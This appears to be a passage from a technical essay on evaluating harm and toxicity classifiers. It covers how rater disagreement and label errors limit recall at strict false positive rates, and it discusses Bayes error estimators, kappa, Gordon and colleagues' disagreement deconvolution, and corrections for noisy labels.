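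In the four-group example, the oracle flags 1,500 texts, with a recall of 55%, an FPR of 0.43% and an AUC of 0.77. Ranking the texts by vote share gives an AUC of 0.94. To reach an FPR of 0.1%, the oracle would have to drop most of its flags at random, which would cut its recall to 13%, compared with 30% for the ranking.

### Asking three raters, or all of them

Now suppose the reference label is the majority vote of three random raters. The label is "harmful" if all three say so, which has probability p³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). Adding these gives

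P(harmful) = 3p² − 2p³.

This moves each vote share away from one half. A share of 0.95 becomes 0.993, 0.6 becomes 0.648, 0.2 becomes 0.104, and 0.002 becomes about 0.00001. The order of the texts doesn't change, so the best classifier flags them in the same order as before.

There are now about 1,510 harmful labels and 98,490 harmless ones. An FPR of 0.1% still allows about 98 false alarms, but flagging the top 500 texts produces fewer than 4. The remaining false alarms leave room to flag 27% of the next group, which brings recall to 671 of 1,510, or 44%. At an FPR of 1%, the same calculation gives a recall of 81%.

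| Reference label | Harmful labels | Recall limit at 0.1% FPR | Recall limit at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1,965 | 30% | 62% |
| Majority of 3 | 1,510 | 44% | 81% |
| Majority of 5 | 1,385 | 51% | 88% |
| Majority of 25 | 1,348 | 77% | over 99% |
| Majority of an unlimited panel | 1,500 | 100% | 100% |

The limit rises partly because the top texts produce fewer false alarms, and partly because many harmful votes no longer count. With one rater, 890 of the harmful labels were on texts that most people consider harmless, compared with only 365 with three raters. The best classifier would catch few of these, so its recall rises when there are fewer of them.

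With unlimited raters, the limit disappears, because a classifier that outputs the true p can predict every majority label. Similarly, in van Dalen's medical simulations, the AUC was 1 for every distribution of risk when all patients above some risk threshold had the event and none below it did.

Larger panels don't help with texts that split raters exactly in half. If the 1,000 texts with a vote share of 0.6 had a share of 0.5 instead, their majority labels would stay random however large the panel grew. The recall limit would then stop at 60% at an FPR of 0.1%, but it would still reach 100% at an FPR of 1%, which is high enough to allow all of the false alarms. Larger panels do settle near-ties, but slowly. If 51% of people would call a text harmful, it takes a panel of nearly 7,000 for the majority label to be "harmful" 95% of the time.

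The texts and the raters' opinions are the same in every row of the table, but the rows test different things. Scoring a classifier against one rater's vote tests whether it can predict what a particular reader will think, while scoring it against the majority of a large panel tests whether it can predict what most readers think. A classifier that flags the 1,500 texts with vote shares above one half matches the large panel's majority on every text. Yet a random reader would disagree with 425 of those flags, and would consider 890 of the unflagged texts harmful.

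Developers therefore can't compare recall figures from test sets with different numbers of raters per text. In this example, a classifier's recall could rise from 62% to 88% at an FPR of 1% because the evaluator replaced single votes with panels of five.

Agreement scores have the same problem. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) deals with it by calculating reliability for the average of k ratings, which many datasets use, rather than for a single rating. The reliability of the invented votes is 0.47 for one rater and 0.73 for the average of three.

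### Which texts set the limit

When the reference label is one random vote, precision is the average vote share of the flagged texts. With 1,965 harmful votes per 100,000 texts, catching 90% of those votes at an FPR of 0.1% would require a precision of 95%, by the precision formula from the first section. Raters would have to agree almost unanimously that the flagged texts are harmful, and those texts would have to hold 90% of all the harmful votes. In the example, the texts with a vote share of 0.95 hold only 24% of them.

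The limit depends on how many texts have each vote share. If 500 of the ordinary texts had a vote share of 0.95 instead, doubling that group, the limit at a false positive rate of 0.1% would rise from 30% to 42%. If 3,500 ordinary texts had a vote share of 0.2 instead, doubling that group, the limit would fall from 30% to 22%. These texts would add 700 harmful votes, but flagging them too would push the false positive rate above 0.1%.

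An even stricter FPR target of 0.01% allows about 10 false alarms, but flagging all 500 of the top texts, which 95% of raters consider harmful, would produce 25. The classifier can therefore flag only some of them, and recall is at most 9%. Higher recall would require texts that fewer than 5% of raters consider harmless.

Such texts can be rare. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of about 24,000 tweets in which a majority of coders labeled 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all coders did so for only 1.3%, or roughly a quarter of those with a majority. This may overstate the share that nearly everyone would call hate speech, because small panels often agree by chance. For example, three random raters will all call a text with a vote share of 0.6 harmful 22% of the time.

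How often raters nearly all agree can also depend on the question they are asked. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, whose dataset includes many borderline comments, participants labelled 39% of the dataset "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and only 8% "very" or "extremely" toxic. An evaluator who converts such a scale to yes or no has to choose the lowest rating that counts as "harmful", and the share of yes votes for each comment depends on that choice.

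### Why kappa does not fix the limit

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe several versions of kappa that define chance differently. The conversion to recall in the previous section used the version for interchangeable raters, with a chance disagreement of 2v(1 − v). Two random raters actually disagree about a text with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaging this over all texts and comparing it with chance gives

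κ = Var(p) / (v(1 − v)),

where Var(p) is the variance of the vote shares across texts. *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN*, a study of a checklist for assessing health research, likewise defines kappa for yes/no items as the variance between the things being rated divided by the total variance.

Kappa therefore depends on the average of p and the average of p², and on nothing else about how the vote shares are spread. Two datasets can match on both averages and still have very different numbers of nearly unanimous texts. Here is an invented pair, each with 100,000 texts:

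- Dataset A has 1,000 texts with a vote share of 0.6. Nobody calls any of the others harmful.
- Dataset B has 300 texts that everyone calls harmful and 1,500 with a vote share of 0.2. Nobody calls any of the others harmful.

Both datasets have 600 harmful votes (1,000 × 0.6 in A and 300 + 1,500 × 0.2 in B). The sum of p² is also the same, at 360 (1,000 × 0.36 in A and 300 + 1,500 × 0.04 in B). Kappa is 0.60 in both. Their limits are far apart:

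| FPR | Recall limit, dataset A | Recall limit, dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 54% |
| 0.24% | 60% | 60% |
| 1% | 100% | 91% |

In dataset B, the classifier can catch half of the harmful votes without any false alarms. In dataset A, two-fifths of the votes on even the most harmful texts are "harmless", so flagging any text produces false alarms. The order reverses at an FPR of 1%, which allows 994 false alarms. That is more than the 400 that flagging dataset A's contested texts would produce, but fewer than the 1,200 for dataset B's. Kappa is therefore not enough to tell which dataset has the higher limit. Neither is AUC, whose best possible value is slightly higher in A (0.998) than in B (0.997), even though A has a much lower limit at an FPR of 0.1%.

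The two curves meet at a recall of 60% and an FPR of 0.24%, which is how one rater would score against another. Kappa and the overall rate of harmful votes determine this point, and kappa equals the rater's recall minus the rater's FPR. So and Sham (2010), in *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants*, use a similar measure for genetic tests, the average difference in predicted risk between people with and without a disease.

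A classifier can imitate a rater by flagging each text with probability p, so the highest possible recall at the rater's FPR is at least the rater's recall. It can be higher, as in the four-group example, where ranking by vote share beat the rater by 14 points. In datasets A and B the two are equal, because each dataset has only one contested group and the best classifier also flags texts from that group at random. Kappa determines this minimum at the rater's own FPR, but a strict target has a lower FPR, where the highest possible recall depends on the texts raters agree on most.

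Other measures based on pairs of votes have the same weakness. Vanbelle and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results when one is rare, which is useful for describing raters. But positive agreement is 60% in both datasets, because it depends on the same two averages. A third vote on each text would start to distinguish the datasets, because all three raters would call about 216 texts harmful in dataset A and 312 in dataset B.

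The limit for a real dataset depends on the whole distribution of vote shares, especially its upper end. Researchers usually have to estimate that distribution from a few votes per text, and their choice of method can change the estimated limit considerably, as *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) found for emotion labels.

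## Estimating the limit from real ratings

To find the recall limit for a real dataset, a researcher has to know how many texts have each vote share. Most published methods estimate something simpler, the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. They are still a good place to start because their problems also affect estimates of recall.

### The Bayes error

The classifier with the fewest errors gives each text its more popular label, so it is wrong only when the rater is in the minority:

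Bayes error = E[min(p, 1 − p)].

In the four-group example from the previous section, this classifier misclassifies 425 harmless and 890 harmful votes out of 100,000, so the Bayes error is about 1.3%.

In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) turn the formula into an estimator. They average min(c, 1 − c) over all texts, where c is a text's soft label. The calculation uses only the soft labels, so the texts don't need to be stored. If the soft labels equal the true vote shares, the estimate is right on average, and with 10,000 texts it falls within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

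The researchers collected multiple labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested the method on them. They estimated a Bayes error of 3.5% for separating shirts, dresses and coats from everything else. A standard neural network had an error of 3.9% when scored against a randomly chosen person's label, so it had little room to improve. The same comparison would be just as useful for a harm classifier, but most harm datasets have only a few votes per text.

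### Why a few votes make the limit look too generous

The soft label from a small panel is a noisy version of p, and the noise doesn't cancel out. Suppose raters are evenly split on a text, so that any classifier will be wrong about it 50% of the time. Three raters will all agree a quarter of the time, which gives an estimated error of zero. Otherwise they will split two to one, which gives an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 0.25, half the true value.

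This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Because min(c, 1 − c) is concave, its average over noisy values of c is at most its value at the average c. With three votes, the estimator averages p(1 − p), which is close to the true value when p is 0.95 (0.0475 instead of 0.05) but well below it when p is 0.6 (0.24 instead of 0.4). In the four-group example, three votes per text would give an estimated Bayes error of 1.0% instead of 1.3%.

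*Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that the average of this estimate never exceeds the true Bayes error. With m votes per text, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m for texts with a clear majority, but can shrink as slowly as 1/√m for texts near an even split. Even with 50 votes, a text that splits raters in half gets an average estimate of 0.44 instead of 0.5.

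*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* measures the bias in a simulation with seven possible labels and a known Bayes error of 26.1%. The simple estimate was too low by 7.2 percentage points with three votes per text and by 4.4 points with five. Its 95% confidence interval missed the true value in all 100 simulated datasets, because the interval accounts for the number of texts but not the number of votes on each. A method that fits a distribution of vote shares to the whole dataset and then adjusts each text's share towards it was off by 0.1 to 0.3 points. But the simulated shares came from the same family of distributions that this method assumes, and real shares may not.

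The same bias affects the recall limit, and by more. Suppose an evaluator with a very large sample of texts like those in the four-group example treats each observed fraction of votes as the true vote share, then applies the formulas for the limit:

| Votes per text | Estimated limit at 0.1% FPR | Estimated limit at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 80% |
| 5 | 41% | 77% |
| 123 | 31% | 64% |
| True vote shares | 30% | 62% |

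With three votes per text, about 670 texts in every 100,000 would get unanimous "harmful" votes. The evaluator would conclude that a classifier could flag all of them without a false alarm, although a third of them have a true vote share of 0.6 or 0.2. Collecting more texts with three votes each would not correct this error.

### When the votes come from a different task

Soft labels can also be wrong because the people who voted did a slightly different task from the people who set the reference labels. Ishida and colleagues found that a neural network's error on the original labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, was lower than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. The soft labels came from a later project, CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each photograph after it had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The original labels were based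 on the full-size pictures, so they were less uncertain. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against labels sampled from CIFAR-10H instead, its error was about equal to the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it.

Ushio and colleagues correct for such a mismatch with isotonic calibration. Besides the soft labels, they need one label per item from the original labelling process. They sort the items by soft label and fit the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best matches the original labels. The fitted probabilities replace the soft labels in the Bayes error formula. As the number of items grows, the result converges on the true Bayes error if the soft labels put the items in the right order. Some error may remain if noise disturbs that order, as it does when each soft label comes from a few votes.

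This could be useful for harm classifiers when a developer has many crowdworkers' votes but wants to score the classifier against rulings under a written policy. One expert ruling per text might be enough to convert the votes, as long as texts that more crowdworkers call harmful are also more likely to break the policy. That condition fails where the policy forbids something most people don't mind or allows something they dislike.

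Calibrated soft labels can still give the wrong Bayes error. In the same paper's example, a perfect classifier could always tell two equally common classes apart, but every item has a soft label of 0.5. These labels are calibrated, because half of the items are positive, but they imply a Bayes error of 50% when the true error is zero. For the same reason, a developer who puts a classifier's calibrated scores into the formulas gets that classifier's own curve, which may be well below the recall limit.

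### Error at the default threshold is not recall at a chosen one

An operator would learn little about rare harm even from a perfect estimate of the Bayes error. In the four-group example, the best possible classifier catches 55% of the harmful votes, but its error is less than one percentage point lower than that of a classifier that never flags anything (1.3% versus 2.0%).

An estimate from real ratings of offensive language has the same weakness. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings* uses MD-Agreement, a dataset of 10,753 texts with five ratings each, and puts the Bayes error between 17% and 21%, or at about 14% after allowing for careless ratings. A public classifier was wrong about 33% of the time, so disagreement between raters could account for between 41% and 64% of its errors, depending on the estimate. But the classifier had not been trained on MD-Agreement, and one that flagged nothing would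 probably have made fewer errors, because only about 30% of the ratings were "offensive". None of these figures measures how much offensive text a classifier could catch at a strict false positive rate (FPR).

Jeong and colleagues come closer, since they estimate the FPR of the classifier that makes the fewest errors. By symmetry, their method also gives the share of harmful labels that this classifier misses, and therefore its recall. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments. They estimate how common each class is by counting the texts with soft labels above and below 0.5. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) point out in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* that this estimate can be wrong however much data there is, and they average the soft labels instead.

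The difference matters when many harmful votes fall on texts that most raters consider harmless. In the four-group example, counting texts gives 1,500 harmful labels instead of 1,965. The estimated FPR hardly changes because harmless labels are so numerous, but the estimated recall is 41% instead of 55%.

With or without this correction, the method, like the Bayes error, concerns errors at the default threshold, a vote share of 0.5. Neither figure determines recall at an FPR of 0.1%.

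### The disagreement deconvolution

Gordon and colleagues developed the best-known estimate of the limit for toxic comments. Their method, the disagreement deconvolution, is meant to remove slips from the ratings while keeping sincere disagreement. They define a rater's primary label for a text as the label the rater would give most often if asked many times with no memory of earlier answers. Any other answer counts as a flip.

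The first step is to measure how often raters contradict themselves. Some datasets contain repeat ratings, in which the same person judged the same text twice. Let r be the share of these pairs in which the two answers differ. If each answer flips independently with probability q, the answers differ when exactly one of them has flipped, so r = 2q(1 − q). Solving for q, which the paper calls p_flip, gives

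p_flip = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

Most texts have too few ratings to estimate a separate flip rate for each one. The researchers therefore group texts by their fraction of harmful votes, in steps of five percentage points, and calculate one flip rate for each group. For comments with between 55% and 60% harmful votes, r was 0.291, which gives a p_flip of about 0.18.

The second step removes the expected flips from the votes. For a yes/no label, the sharpened vote share is

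(c − p_flip) / (1 − 2 p_flip),

or zero if that would be negative. For a comment with 6 harmful votes out of 10, this gives 0.65 for "harmful" and 0.35 for "harmless". The paper's text prints 0.54 and 0.28 for the same comment and describes the remaining 18% as non-primary labels. These figures are what the formula gives after multiplying both shares by 1 − p_flip. The ratio between them is the same, so the discrepancy doesn't change the balance of labels on this comment. It might slightly reduce the weight of contested comments in the results, because the researchers discard the draws that come up "non-primary".

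In the third step, they draw ten labels for each text from the sharpened shares and use these as a new test set. They then score the oracle from the previous section, which always predicts the majority label. The oracle would be perfect against ordinary majority labels, but it loses points against the new labels whenever a rater's settled opinion differs from the majority.

The estimated flip rate, r, depends on strong assumptions. If raters remember their first answer, they will repeat it, and r will be too low. Averaging over different kinds of rater also lowers the estimate. Suppose half of the raters never flip on a certain kind of comment and the other half answer at random. The average flip rate is then 25%, but the formula gives 15%.

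Sharpening can also remove too much disagreement. If 9 of 10 raters call a comment harmful and the flip rate for such comments is at least 10%, the sharpened share is 100%, and the dissenting rating no longer counts. That is correct if the dissenter clicked the wrong button. But if the dissent was sincere, flagging the comment should still add to the false positive rate, and after sharpening it doesn't. Comments like this one largely determine the recall limit at an FPR of 0.1%.

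### What the method found for toxic comments

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a Jigsaw dataset of 1.8 million comments, each rated by between four and ten people. It contains 100,696 repeat ratings. They compared three versions of the test set, and the last column below is inferred from their results in a way explained further on:

| How flips were estimated | Average flip rate | Oracle's AUC | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
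|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (raw votes) | 0 | 0.697 | 0.710 | 41.3% | 1.9% |
| Repeat ratings | 12.2% | 0.734 | 0.774 | 49.4% | 2.6% |
| Singular value decomposition | 16.3% | 0.806 | 0.806 | 62.3% | 1.1% |

Singular value decomposition, a technique from recommender systems, is meant for datasets without repeat ratings. It uses patterns in who rated what to predict each rater's answer to each comment, and wrong predictions are counted as flips.

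The oracle's recall thus ranges from 41% to 62% for the same comments and votes, depending on how many of those votes the researchers attribute to slips. Their range of 47.7% to 49.6% for the version based on repeat ratings reflects only the uncertainty in r, not the choice of method.

The method was checked on 577 comments that some people had rated at least three times. Each person's most common answer to a comment served as the primary label, giving 2,662 labels. Applying the deconvolution to a single answer from each person moved the oracle's accuracy 27% closer to its value for the primary labels and its AUC 36% closer, so most of the gap remained. On these comments, people departed from their usual answer 10.1% of the time. The estimate from repeat ratings was 11.2%, and the estimate from singular value decomposition was 13.6%. These overestimates suggest that the recall of 62% is too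 high, because its calculation counts too much disagreement as error.

Gordon and colleagues ran the same analysis on CIFAR-10H, the photographs mentioned above. The oracle was 91.1% accurate, or 90.1% on the raw votes. They conclude that disagreement is a much smaller problem for image recognition than for toxicity, but the two sets of results use different measures. If the implied FPR is roughly right, the oracle is also at least 90% accurate on the Jigsaw comments, since most comments are plainly harmless. Toxicity looks much worse mainly because it was measured by precision and recall, which depend mostly on the minority of comments that raters disagree about. That is a good reason to report precision and recall, but it means the comparison doesn't show how much more people disagree about toxicity than about photographs.

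### Whether any classifier could score higher

As the previous section explained, Gordon and colleagues are wrong to treat the oracle's AUC as the highest possible. One of their own results shows that the oracle's recall isn't the highest possible either. They tested a real neural network, built to a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition, and its recall on the adjusted test set was 49.9%, compared with 49.4% for the oracle. It reached this recall by flagging many more comments than the oracle did, and its precision was only 51.4%.

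A recall figure means little without the FPR that goes with it, which the paper doesn't report. It is possible to infer it from the AUC. Because the oracle answers only yes or no, its ROC curve consists of two straight lines that meet at a single point, and the area under them is

AUC = (1 + recall − FPR) / 2.

An AUC of 0.734 and a recall of 0.494 imply an FPR of about 2.6%, but this estimate is rough. Combined with the published precision, it would mean that 15% of the labels in the adjusted test set were toxic. The same calculation for the raw votes gives 10%, and sharpening could not have added that many toxic labels. If the toxic share was about 10%, the precision and recall imply an FPR of about 1.6%.

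No classifier can beat the oracle against these labels at the oracle's own FPR, because flagging only the comments with vote shares above one half is the best possible selection for that number of false alarms. At other FPRs, a ranking by vote share can beat it, so the oracle's AUC in the four-group example was only 0.77, compared with 0.94 for the ranking.

Gordon and colleagues report that the real network's AUC fell from 0.973 on ordinary majority labels to 0.726 on the adjusted ones. The 0.726 fits the network's adjusted recall and precision well if the researchers first converted its scores to yes-or-no predictions. If they did, part of the fall came from discarding the scores rather than from disagreement between raters.

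The paper judges yes-or-no answers because a platform must eventually decide whether to remove a comment. But the operator chooses the threshold for that decision, and an operator who can't tolerate an FPR of 2% will not choose the oracle's threshold.

Having few votes per comment also inflates the oracle's score, because the evaluator scores the oracle on the same votes that determined its answer. On a comment that divides people evenly, an oracle that sees three votes will agree with 75% of them on average, but with only 50% of new raters. With raw votes, its error rate is the same quantity as the estimate by Ishida and colleagues and has the same bias. Jigsaw's comments have at least four votes each, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Slips make the raw scores too low, but small panels make them too high, so they are not the safe lower bound that the paper assumes.

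The results still give a rough idea of the limit at a stricter FPR. Recall can't rise when fewer false positives are allowed, so if the oracle's FPR is between 1.6% and 2.6%, the limit at 1% is at most 49% on the adjusted labels. There is also a lower bound, because a classifier could flag a random subset of what the oracle flags. If the oracle's FPR is 2.6%, that would give a recall of 19% at an FPR of 1%, and 2% at an FPR of 0.1%. The limit for these comments is therefore between 19% and 49% at an FPR of 1%, and between 2% and 49% at 0.1%, though the second range is too wide to be of much use.

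### What it would take to measure the limit

Nobody appears to have published a recall limit at an FPR of 0.1% for harm ratings, or at any other chosen FPR. The nearest work is *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, which estimates the best possible AUC. It uses the fact that, when one of two texts is labelled harmful and the other harmless, a ranking by vote share puts them in the wrong order as seldom as possible. Averaging over all pairs gives

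best AUC = 1 − E[min(p(1 − p′), p′(1 − p))] / (2v(1 − v)),

where p and p′ are the vote shares of two random texts and v is the overall share of harmful votes. Applied to the four-group example, the formula gives the 0.94 mentioned above. The researchers tested it on images, pairs of sentences and reviews of conference papers, but not on harm. As the previous section showed, a high AUC is compatible with very low recall at a strict FPR.

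A direct measurement would need a random sample of real traffic (or a sample with known weights), a large number of texts, and many raters per text. Existing datasets don't combine all three. The sample has to reflect real traffic because the FPR depends on how many ordinary harmless texts there are. It has to be large because false alarms are rare at a low FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best classifier in the four-group example raises about 98 false alarms per 100,000 texts. A sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten, and chance alone could easily change that number by a third. The DICES conversations have 123 raters each, enough to estimate vote shares well, but there are only 350 of them. At an FPR of 0.1%, the conversations a classifier flags could have at most 43 harmless votes in total. Flagging a single conversation that 65% of raters called harmful and 35% called harmless would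 reach that limit.

Finally, the texts that most people call harmful need many votes. Jigsaw instead assigned extra raters to the comments that divided the first few. This helps settle the majority label, but it leaves the unanimous comments with the fewest votes. A comment that 80% of people consider toxic will get four "toxic" votes out of four 41% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1% the difference between 80% and 99% strongly affects the estimated limit.

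A statistical model can't fully make up for missing votes. With k votes per text, the data determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵏ, and kappa uses only the first two. Any detail about the upper end of the vote-share distribution beyond these k averages has to come from the model's assumptions.

Collecting enough ratings would be feasible. An evaluator could collect five votes on each of 100,000 random texts, then 100 more on every text with at least two harmful votes and on a random sample of the others. In the four-group example, about 2,300 texts would have at least two harmful votes, so the total would be fewer than a million ratings. Jigsaw's dataset contains at least 7 million. The evaluator should calculate the final vote shares from the second round only, because texts that qualified by luck in the first round would otherwise look more harmful than they are.

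An evaluator can at least bracket the limit with existing data. Treating the observed fractions as true vote shares gives an estimate that is too high on average. To get an estimate that is too low, the evaluator can set aside one vote per text, rank the texts by the remaining votes and measure recall against the vote set aside. This estimate is low because the remaining votes act as a classifier, and no classifier can beat the limit except by chance. In the four-group example at an FPR of 0.1%, where the true limit is 30%, ranking by three votes and scoring against a fourth would give 21%, while the first method would give 44%. With five votes for ranking and a sixth for scoring, the range would narrow to 26–41%.

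An evaluator can also test such an estimate without knowing the true value, using a method that *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* adapts from earlier work on the Bayes error. The evaluator replaces a known share of the labels with random ones and checks whether the estimate changes by the right amount. If 20% of the votes in the four-group example were replaced by random votes with the same overall share of "harmful", the best AUC should fall from 0.94 to 0.85. An estimator that gave any other value would be biased. The effect of random votes on recall and FPR is just as easy to calculate, so the same test would work for a recall limit.

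## How wrong labels distort the low end of the ROC curve

The recall limit comes from sincere differences of opinion, which more careful checking can't remove, but some labels are simply wrong. For example, a tired reviewer applying a written policy may label a message acceptable when it plainly breaks the rules. If a classifier flags that message, the evaluator counts the correct flag as a false positive. Such errors make the classifier appear to catch less harm than it does, and can lead operators to set a stricter threshold than necessary. Both effects are largest at very low false positive rates.

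### What hidden positives do to a perfect classifier

Let a be the share of texts labelled harmless that are in fact harmful, and b the share of texts labelled harmful that are in fact harmless. A harmful text with a harmless label is a hidden positive. Suppose for now that the errors are random within each true class, so that a classifier flags hidden positives as often as it flags other harmful texts. If its true FPR is F and its true recall is R, then

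measured FPR = (1 − a)F + aR

measured recall = (1 − b)R + bF.

The first equation adds two kinds of flag on texts labelled harmless (real false alarms and hidden positives). The second does the same for texts labelled harmful. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) starts from the same equations, written in terms of misses instead of recall.

At a low FPR, aR can easily exceed the contribution from real false alarms. If a is 0.5% and b is 10%, a classifier that catches 60% of harm at a true FPR of 0.1% has a measured FPR of 0.4% and a measured recall of 54%. Three-quarters of its apparent false alarms are harmful items mislabeled as benign. An operator with a target FPR of 0.1% would reject this classifier, or raise its threshold until it caught far less harm.

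Wrong labels can make even a perfect classifier appear to have poor recall at a low FPR. Suppose the test set has 10,000 texts labelled harmless, 50 of which are actually harmful, and 1,000 labelled harmful, 900 of which really are. The classifier scores all 950 harmful texts above every harmless one. A measured FPR of 0.1% allows it to flag ten texts labelled harmless, and the first ten it flags are all mislabelled harmful texts. If it scores mislabelled texts like the other harmful ones, it reaches this limit after flagging about a fifth of the harmful texts (10 of the 50 mislabelled ones and about 180 of the other 900). Its measured recall is therefore about 18%, although every text it flagged is harmful.

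In general, if the target FPR α is below a, the highest measured recall is (1 − b)α/a. If α is above a, the highest measured recall is about 1 − b. With b at 10%, this gives:

| Hidden positives among texts labelled harmless (a) | Highest measured recall at 0.1% FPR | Highest measured recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2% | 45% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 18% | 90% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 45% |
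| 5% | 1.8% | 18% |

AUC gives almost no warning of this. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2.

If 0.5% of the harmless labels are wrong and all the harmful ones are right, a perfect classifier's AUC falls only from 1 to 0.9975, but its recall at an FPR of 0.1% falls from 100% to 20%. These errors can also change which of two classifiers has the higher recall at a given measured FPR, though not which has the higher AUC. Blanchard and colleagues show that the best ranking of texts stays the same, but a given measured FPR corresponds to a different point on the curve. Comparing two classifiers at a measured FPR of 0.1% may therefore mean comparing them at a true FPR of 0.01%, where the other classifier could have the higher recall.

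The mix of texts affects both a, the share of texts labeled harmless that are actually harmful, and b, the share labeled harmful that are actually harmless, as does the reviewers' care. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of harmful texts and label 1% of harmless ones harmful. In a test set that is half harmful, a is 9% and b is 1%, so a perfect classifier's measured recall at an FPR of 0.1% is about 1%. If only 1% of the texts are harmful, a falls to 0.1%, but b rises to 52% because harmless texts labeled harmful now outnumber correctly labeled harmful ones. The measured recall is then 47%. A balanced benchmark is therefore particularly bad for measuring recall at a strict FPR, unless its "harmless" labels are almost all correct.

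### Why algebra doesn't repair the curve

An evaluator who knows a and b can solve the two equations for the true rates:

F = ((1 − b) × measured FPR − a × measured recall) / (1 − a − b)

R = ((1 − a) × measured recall − b × measured FPR) / (1 − a − b).

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the same solution for data in which unlabelled items stand in for negative ones. The solution requires a + b to be less than 1, which is a mild condition. The difficulty is that a has to be known very precisely. Suppose a classifier has a measured FPR of 0.3% and a measured recall of 50%, and b is 10%:

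| Assumed a | Corrected FPR | Corrected recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.08% | 56% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 56% |
| 0.6% | −0.03% | 56% |

The correction works well for recall, which hardly depends on a. It is less reliable for the FPR because it subtracts half of a from 0.27%, and these two numbers are almost the same size. The corrected FPR is zero when a is 0.54% and negative when a is higher. The classifier meets an FPR target of 0.1% only if a is above 0.36%.

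To know a that precisely, an evaluator would have to recheck many texts. If the true value is 0.5%, estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence requires a random sample of about 19,000 texts labelled harmless. The recheck must also be nearly free of errors, because wrongly marking one in a thousand harmless texts as harmful would raise the estimate by about 0.1 points.

Estimating a and b from the noisy data alone requires an extra assumption. Blanchard and colleagues assume that neither true class can be written as a mixture containing the other. For harm, this roughly means that some kinds of text are always harmful and some are always harmless. Without the assumption, many combinations of noise rates fit the same data, and their method returns the one with the most noise. If the assumption fails, the method may overestimate a, which makes the corrected FPR too low.

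Jain and colleagues tested their correction on twelve datasets in which they had hidden some of the positive labels. It usually brought the AUC closer to its true value. On data from a bank, correcting with the true noise rates reduced the error in the AUC from 0.042 to 0.007, but correcting with estimated rates increased it to between 0.088 and 0.115. They also warn that corrected rates can be negative, or that recall can appear to fall as the FPR rises. Their algorithm drops the impossible points and then smooths out any dips. The result looks like a proper ROC curve, but many of the dropped points may come from the low-FPR end, which is the part an operator needs.

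### When errors cluster on difficult texts

Reviewers probably don't make errors at random. They are more likely to miss a veiled threat than an open one, and a classifier is also likely to give the veiled threat a lower score. Whatever the pattern of errors,

measured FPR = (1 − a)F₀ + aH,

where F₀ is the share of correctly labelled harmless texts that the classifier flags and H is the share of hidden positives that it flags. If errors are random, H equals the true recall. If they cluster on borderline texts, H is lower, and hidden positives do less damage.

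Clustering also makes the algebraic correction misleading. In the example above, with a at 0.5%, we got a corrected FPR of 0.02% by assuming that the classifier flags about 56% of hidden positives. If it flags only 10% of them, F₀ is 0.25%. An operator who trusted the correction would expect fewer than a tenth of the false alarms that actually occur.

The direction of the distortion is easier to predict than its size. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) show that if a reference set of supposedly normal items contains undetected outliers, a threshold set on it ends up too strict as long as outliers tend to score higher than normal items. For a harm classifier with a target FPR of 0.1%, the threshold will be too strict if the classifier flags more than 0.1% of the harmful items mislabeled as harmless. Almost any useful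 classifier would, unless someone wrote those items specifically to evade it.

Clustered errors can also change which classifier looks best. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the best ranking survives if errors become more common as texts approach an even chance of being harmful, under some further conditions. If an error is equally likely in both directions and happens with probability f, a text that is harmful with probability p gets a harmful label with probability

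f + (1 − 2f)p.

If a text's label is flipped with probability f, whatever its true class, a probability of one half stays the same but every other value changes. A true probability of 0.95 becomes 0.93 if f is 2% and 0.86 if f is 10%. A threshold of one half therefore still selects the same texts, but a strict threshold doesn't, and correcting it requires the error rate for each kind of text. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) allows the error rate to depend on both the text and its true class, but its guarantees concern the classifier with the fewest errors overall, not one held to a strict false positive rate.

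The ranking can change if label errors depend on something other than how borderline a text is. Suppose openly worded requests of one kind are harmful 95% of the time and reviewers always label them correctly. Requests in a professional disguise are harmful 99% of the time, but reviewers mislabel 10% of them. The disguised requests are then labeled harmful only 89% of the time, so a classifier scores better on the test set by ranking them below the open ones. A classifier trained on labels with the same errors could learn this ranking.

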